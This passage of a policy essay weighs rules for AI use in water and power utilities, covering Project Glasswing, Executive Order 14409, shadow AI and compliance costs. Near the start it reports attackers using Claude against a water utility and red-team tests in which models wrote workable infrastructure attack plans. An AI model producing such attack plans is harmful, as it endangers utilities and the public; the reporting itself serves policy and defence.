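A broad ban could do the most harm in cybersecurity, since attackers will use capable models whether or not operators are allowed to. In January 2026, attackers used Claude to find the monitoring interfaces of a Mexican water utility but failed to get into its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The same article reports that the security company Frenos tested three leading commercial models, which used information Frenos supplied to write workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, so the 90% is not a success rate for real attacks.

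Defenders also start from a weak position. Substations often run software that is years or decades old. The fastest AI-assisted attacks go from first access to data theft in 25 minutes, while the average company takes days to notice an intruder, according to industry figures in Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026).

A regulator can avoid most of this problem by restricting the use of AI to control infrastructure but not its use to defend infrastructure. Engineers can let a model search a copy of a pump controller's software for flaws without connecting the model to the pump. The EU's high-risk category already excludes tools intended only for cybersecurity.

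Finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than earlier models, searched more than 1,000 open-source projects in early 2026. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws it rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real. But by 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of the reports were recent, so the share should have risen since, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A waterworks would have more trouble keeping up, since it can't patch a running plant quickly. Attackers would also want to steal a long list of unfixed flaws.

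### Limited access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but in April it gave about 50 organisations access under Project Glasswing. Infrastructure security firms seemed to have little presence in that group, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power and water, and required each to meet its security conditions first. Duke Energy and other utilities got access in late summer, after months of asking Anthropic and the government for the company's most powerful models.

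The argument for a limited release was that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. A utility that got access at the beginning of September would have a head start of three to nine months, which is short because most utilities need more than a year to take an AI project from pilot to full rollout.

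In October Anthropic started supplying models and engineers to companies that already protect infrastructure, such as Dragos and Rockwell Automation. This suits a utility with no security team. However, Sabin noted in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) that it was unclear who would pay for the computing or how the companies would test fixes without disrupting service.

### Executive Order 14409

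President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced the June expansion. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They may also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. This part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

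A utility on the list of partners waits at most 30 days, far less than the months that Duke Energy waited. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Utilities not on the list may wait much longer, and it is hard for them to find out why. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) makes the milder point that developers who refuse to take part risk official scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

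The order also set up a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. In July, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws. Funding may be a problem, because the order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, did not specifically request funds for it for the 2027 financial year.

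### Is the model the right thing to vet?

David Mussington, who ran infrastructure security at CISA until January 2024, thinks that vetting models is a mistake. He was writing in May, when the administration was considering mandatory approval before release, but his argument also applies to the voluntary scheme. He argues in *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* (HSToday, 2026) that hacking ability depends on the model, the computing power and the "harness", the software that gives a model tools and divides up its work. Researchers using such a harness with a mid-range model that anyone can download found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome, two of them critical, and Google confirmed them all. A government that vets only the newest models would have missed this capability.

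The Frenos tests are mixed evidence for Mussington's argument. The best downloadable model produced a workable attack plan in 36% of attempts, compared with about 90% for the leading commercial models, so the choice of model still made a large difference. Mussington could reply that a better harness would narrow the gap. He also makes an exception for industrial systems for now, because general models have seen little of the specialised languages that plant equipment uses. In May the leading models completed an average of 1.3 of the 7 steps in realistic attacks on such systems. Mussington proposes that governments move from monitoring to actively deploying defences once models reach 4 steps.

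He is more convincing about who gets help. The first Glasswing partners were large American companies, and the utilities with the weakest defences were not among them. The June expansion answered some of this criticism, and many of the new partners are vendors whose software thousands of other organisations use. But a town waterworks still needs someone to install the improved software.

### Do bans push AI use out of sight?

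Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 32 managers at 27 Australian operators in energy, water and communications. Managers at 26 of the 27 said shadow AI was common, and some estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used it. Employees mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look things up and write code. No manager reported unapproved AI agents or unapproved use in safety-critical work. The incidents they reported were mainly leaks, such as staff uploading engineering drawings to ChatGPT.

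The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Managers elsewhere thought that bans would fail because staff would switch to their own phones, where the employer couldn't see what they did. These claims are compatible, because a ban can reduce total use while increasing hidden use. Suppose 100 employees use chatbots, 80 on company computers and 20 on their own phones. If the company blocks the tools and half of the 100 stop while the other 50 use their phones, total use halves but hidden use rises from 20 people to 50.

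The study can't show which effect is larger in practice, because it has no before-and-after counts and relies on what senior managers know or will admit. The organisation that reported no shadow AI may be unable to see AI use on its employees' phones. There is no good evidence here that bans increase total use, but there is reasonable but indirect evidence that they make the remaining use harder to see.

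Timing seems to affect shadow use, meaning the use of unapproved AI tools. One manager said, "By the time we put those policies in place, people were already using ChatGPT". Approved tools such as Microsoft Copilot reduced shadow use but did not end it. Cost and four- to five-year budget cycles delayed approved tools, so a regulator that makes approval slower or more expensive could encourage shadow use even without a ban.

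None of this weakens a limit that equipment enforces, such as the relay on the chlorine pump, but rules on who may consult which chatbot are much easier to evade.

### Small utilities and their customers

Many compliance costs are the same for small utilities as for large ones. If testing and record-keeping cost $40,000 a year, a utility with 400,000 customers pays 10 cents per customer, and one with 400 customers pays $100 per customer. The United States has about 156,000 public water systems, and more than 97% of them serve fewer than 10,000 customers, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. Many have hardly any IT or security staff.

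Customers usually pay for restrictions if the utility can raise its prices. Water utilities depend on local politicians for price increases, and the Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* blames this dependence for their chronic underfunding. Power companies may be unable to recover spending on technology through their rates (Mak, *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, 2026). Requiring plants to keep staff who can run them by hand would be especially hard on small water systems. In a survey that the Aspen Institute cites, 52% of full-time water operators planned to retire within ten years.

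AI companies have offered help, but not on this scale. Anthropic set aside $15 million in credits for state, local and tribal governments, with up to $100,000 each for the smaller ones (StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*). That is enough for 150 grants of the full amount. The credits also don't cover the staff needed to use them. Andy Bochman, a water consultant, thinks only the best-resourced utilities should experiment with AI agents in or near their operations (*AI Guardrails #4*). A small utility that took this advice would also avoid most of the compliance costs.

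Water utilities support some requirements. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) supports a bill to create an independent body that would write minimum cybersecurity rules for the sector under federal oversight. The association also wants federal grants to continue.

### Do the rules favour large AI suppliers?

A common complaint is that large companies can afford compliance and new ones can't. This is plausible for rules that require a technical file for each product, since the file costs about the same whether the supplier sells one system or a thousand. The EU's exemption for designs already on sale before December 2027 also helps established suppliers, since a company that enters the market in 2028 can't use it. In the United States, developers that stay out of the voluntary scheme may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, according to Mondaq (2026).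 Start-ups have fewer people to spare for taking part in the scheme.

Some evidence also counts against the complaint. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only the largest developers, and the EU doesn't require suppliers of infrastructure systems to pay for an outside assessment. A limit on a plant's equipment requires nothing from the supplier, so a start-up that can't afford 300,000 test runs could still sell an assistant to a waterworks whose relay blocks dangerous doses.

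All of this evidence comes from reading the rules. A real test would compare suppliers' market shares before and after a rule took effect, but the main rules are too new for that. The complaint is probably right about paperwork and wrong about physical limits, which gives regulators another reason to prefer physical limits.

### The public's share

Without restrictions, the public bears much of the risk. Suppose an AI saves a town's small utility $200,000 a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so the town would be better off without the AI. But if the utility and its insurer can pay only $5 million, their expected loss is $50,000 a year, and the utility has a good reason to use the AI. After an accident, people who fall ill, and perhaps taxpayers, would bear the rest of the damage.

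The numbers are invented, and a 1% chance may be far too high for an AI that only gives advice. But the utility's interest would differ from the town's at any probability, because the gap depends on what the utility can pay. Customers would see the cost of a restriction in their bills every year, but would notice the cost of not having one only after an accident.

### Undoing a mistake

Restricting an AI that turns out to be sound and installing one that turns out to be faulty are both mistakes that someone has to undo. In an invented example, an AI would save a waterworks $100,000 a year. If the AI is banned and the regulator finds after three years that it is sound, the utility needs a fourth year to install it and so misses $400,000 in savings. If the AI is allowed but is faulty, the utility finds out after three years of use and has to remove it. Removal costs $800,000 if nobody can run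 the plant without the AI, and $100,000 if the utility has spent $30,000 a year keeping its staff in practice.

| Policy | Result over four years if the AI is sound | Result if the AI is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | $0 | $0 |
| AI without a fallback | $400,000 | -$500,000 |
| AI with a fallback | $280,000 | $110,000 |

Leaving accidents aside, the ban is better than AI without a fallback only if the chance of a fault is above 44%. AI with a fallback is better than AI without one if that chance is above about 16%, and it is better than the ban whether or not a fault occurs. Counting accidents would make the ban and the fallback look better. A village with three employees might not be able to maintain a fallback for $30,000 a year, in which case the ban might be its best option.

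There is little evidence about either kind of mistake. In 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone on 12 June. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Slaughter and May, although organisations outside the United States still faced limits on Mythos. An 18-day interruption reveals little about the cost of a rule that lasts for years. Restrictions can also be slow to undo, as in nuclear regulation, where the NRC was still trying to loosen its licensing rules in 2026.

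The closest case of removing embedded AI is military. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) that the US Department of War and other agencies were using Claude extensively for "mission-critical" work. After a dispute with the department, Anthropic promised to help with "a smooth transition". This suggests that removal takes planning, but it doesn't show how much removal costs, and a department with a huge budget is a poor guide to what a waterworks would face. The Australian interviews are closer to the subject, and in them staff kept using public chatbots after their employers introduced policies and approved replacements, even though a chatbot is about the easiest kind of AI to give up.

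A regulator could get better figures fairly cheaply by asking a few utilities that already rely on an AI assistant to work without it for a month and record the overtime, delays and mistakes.
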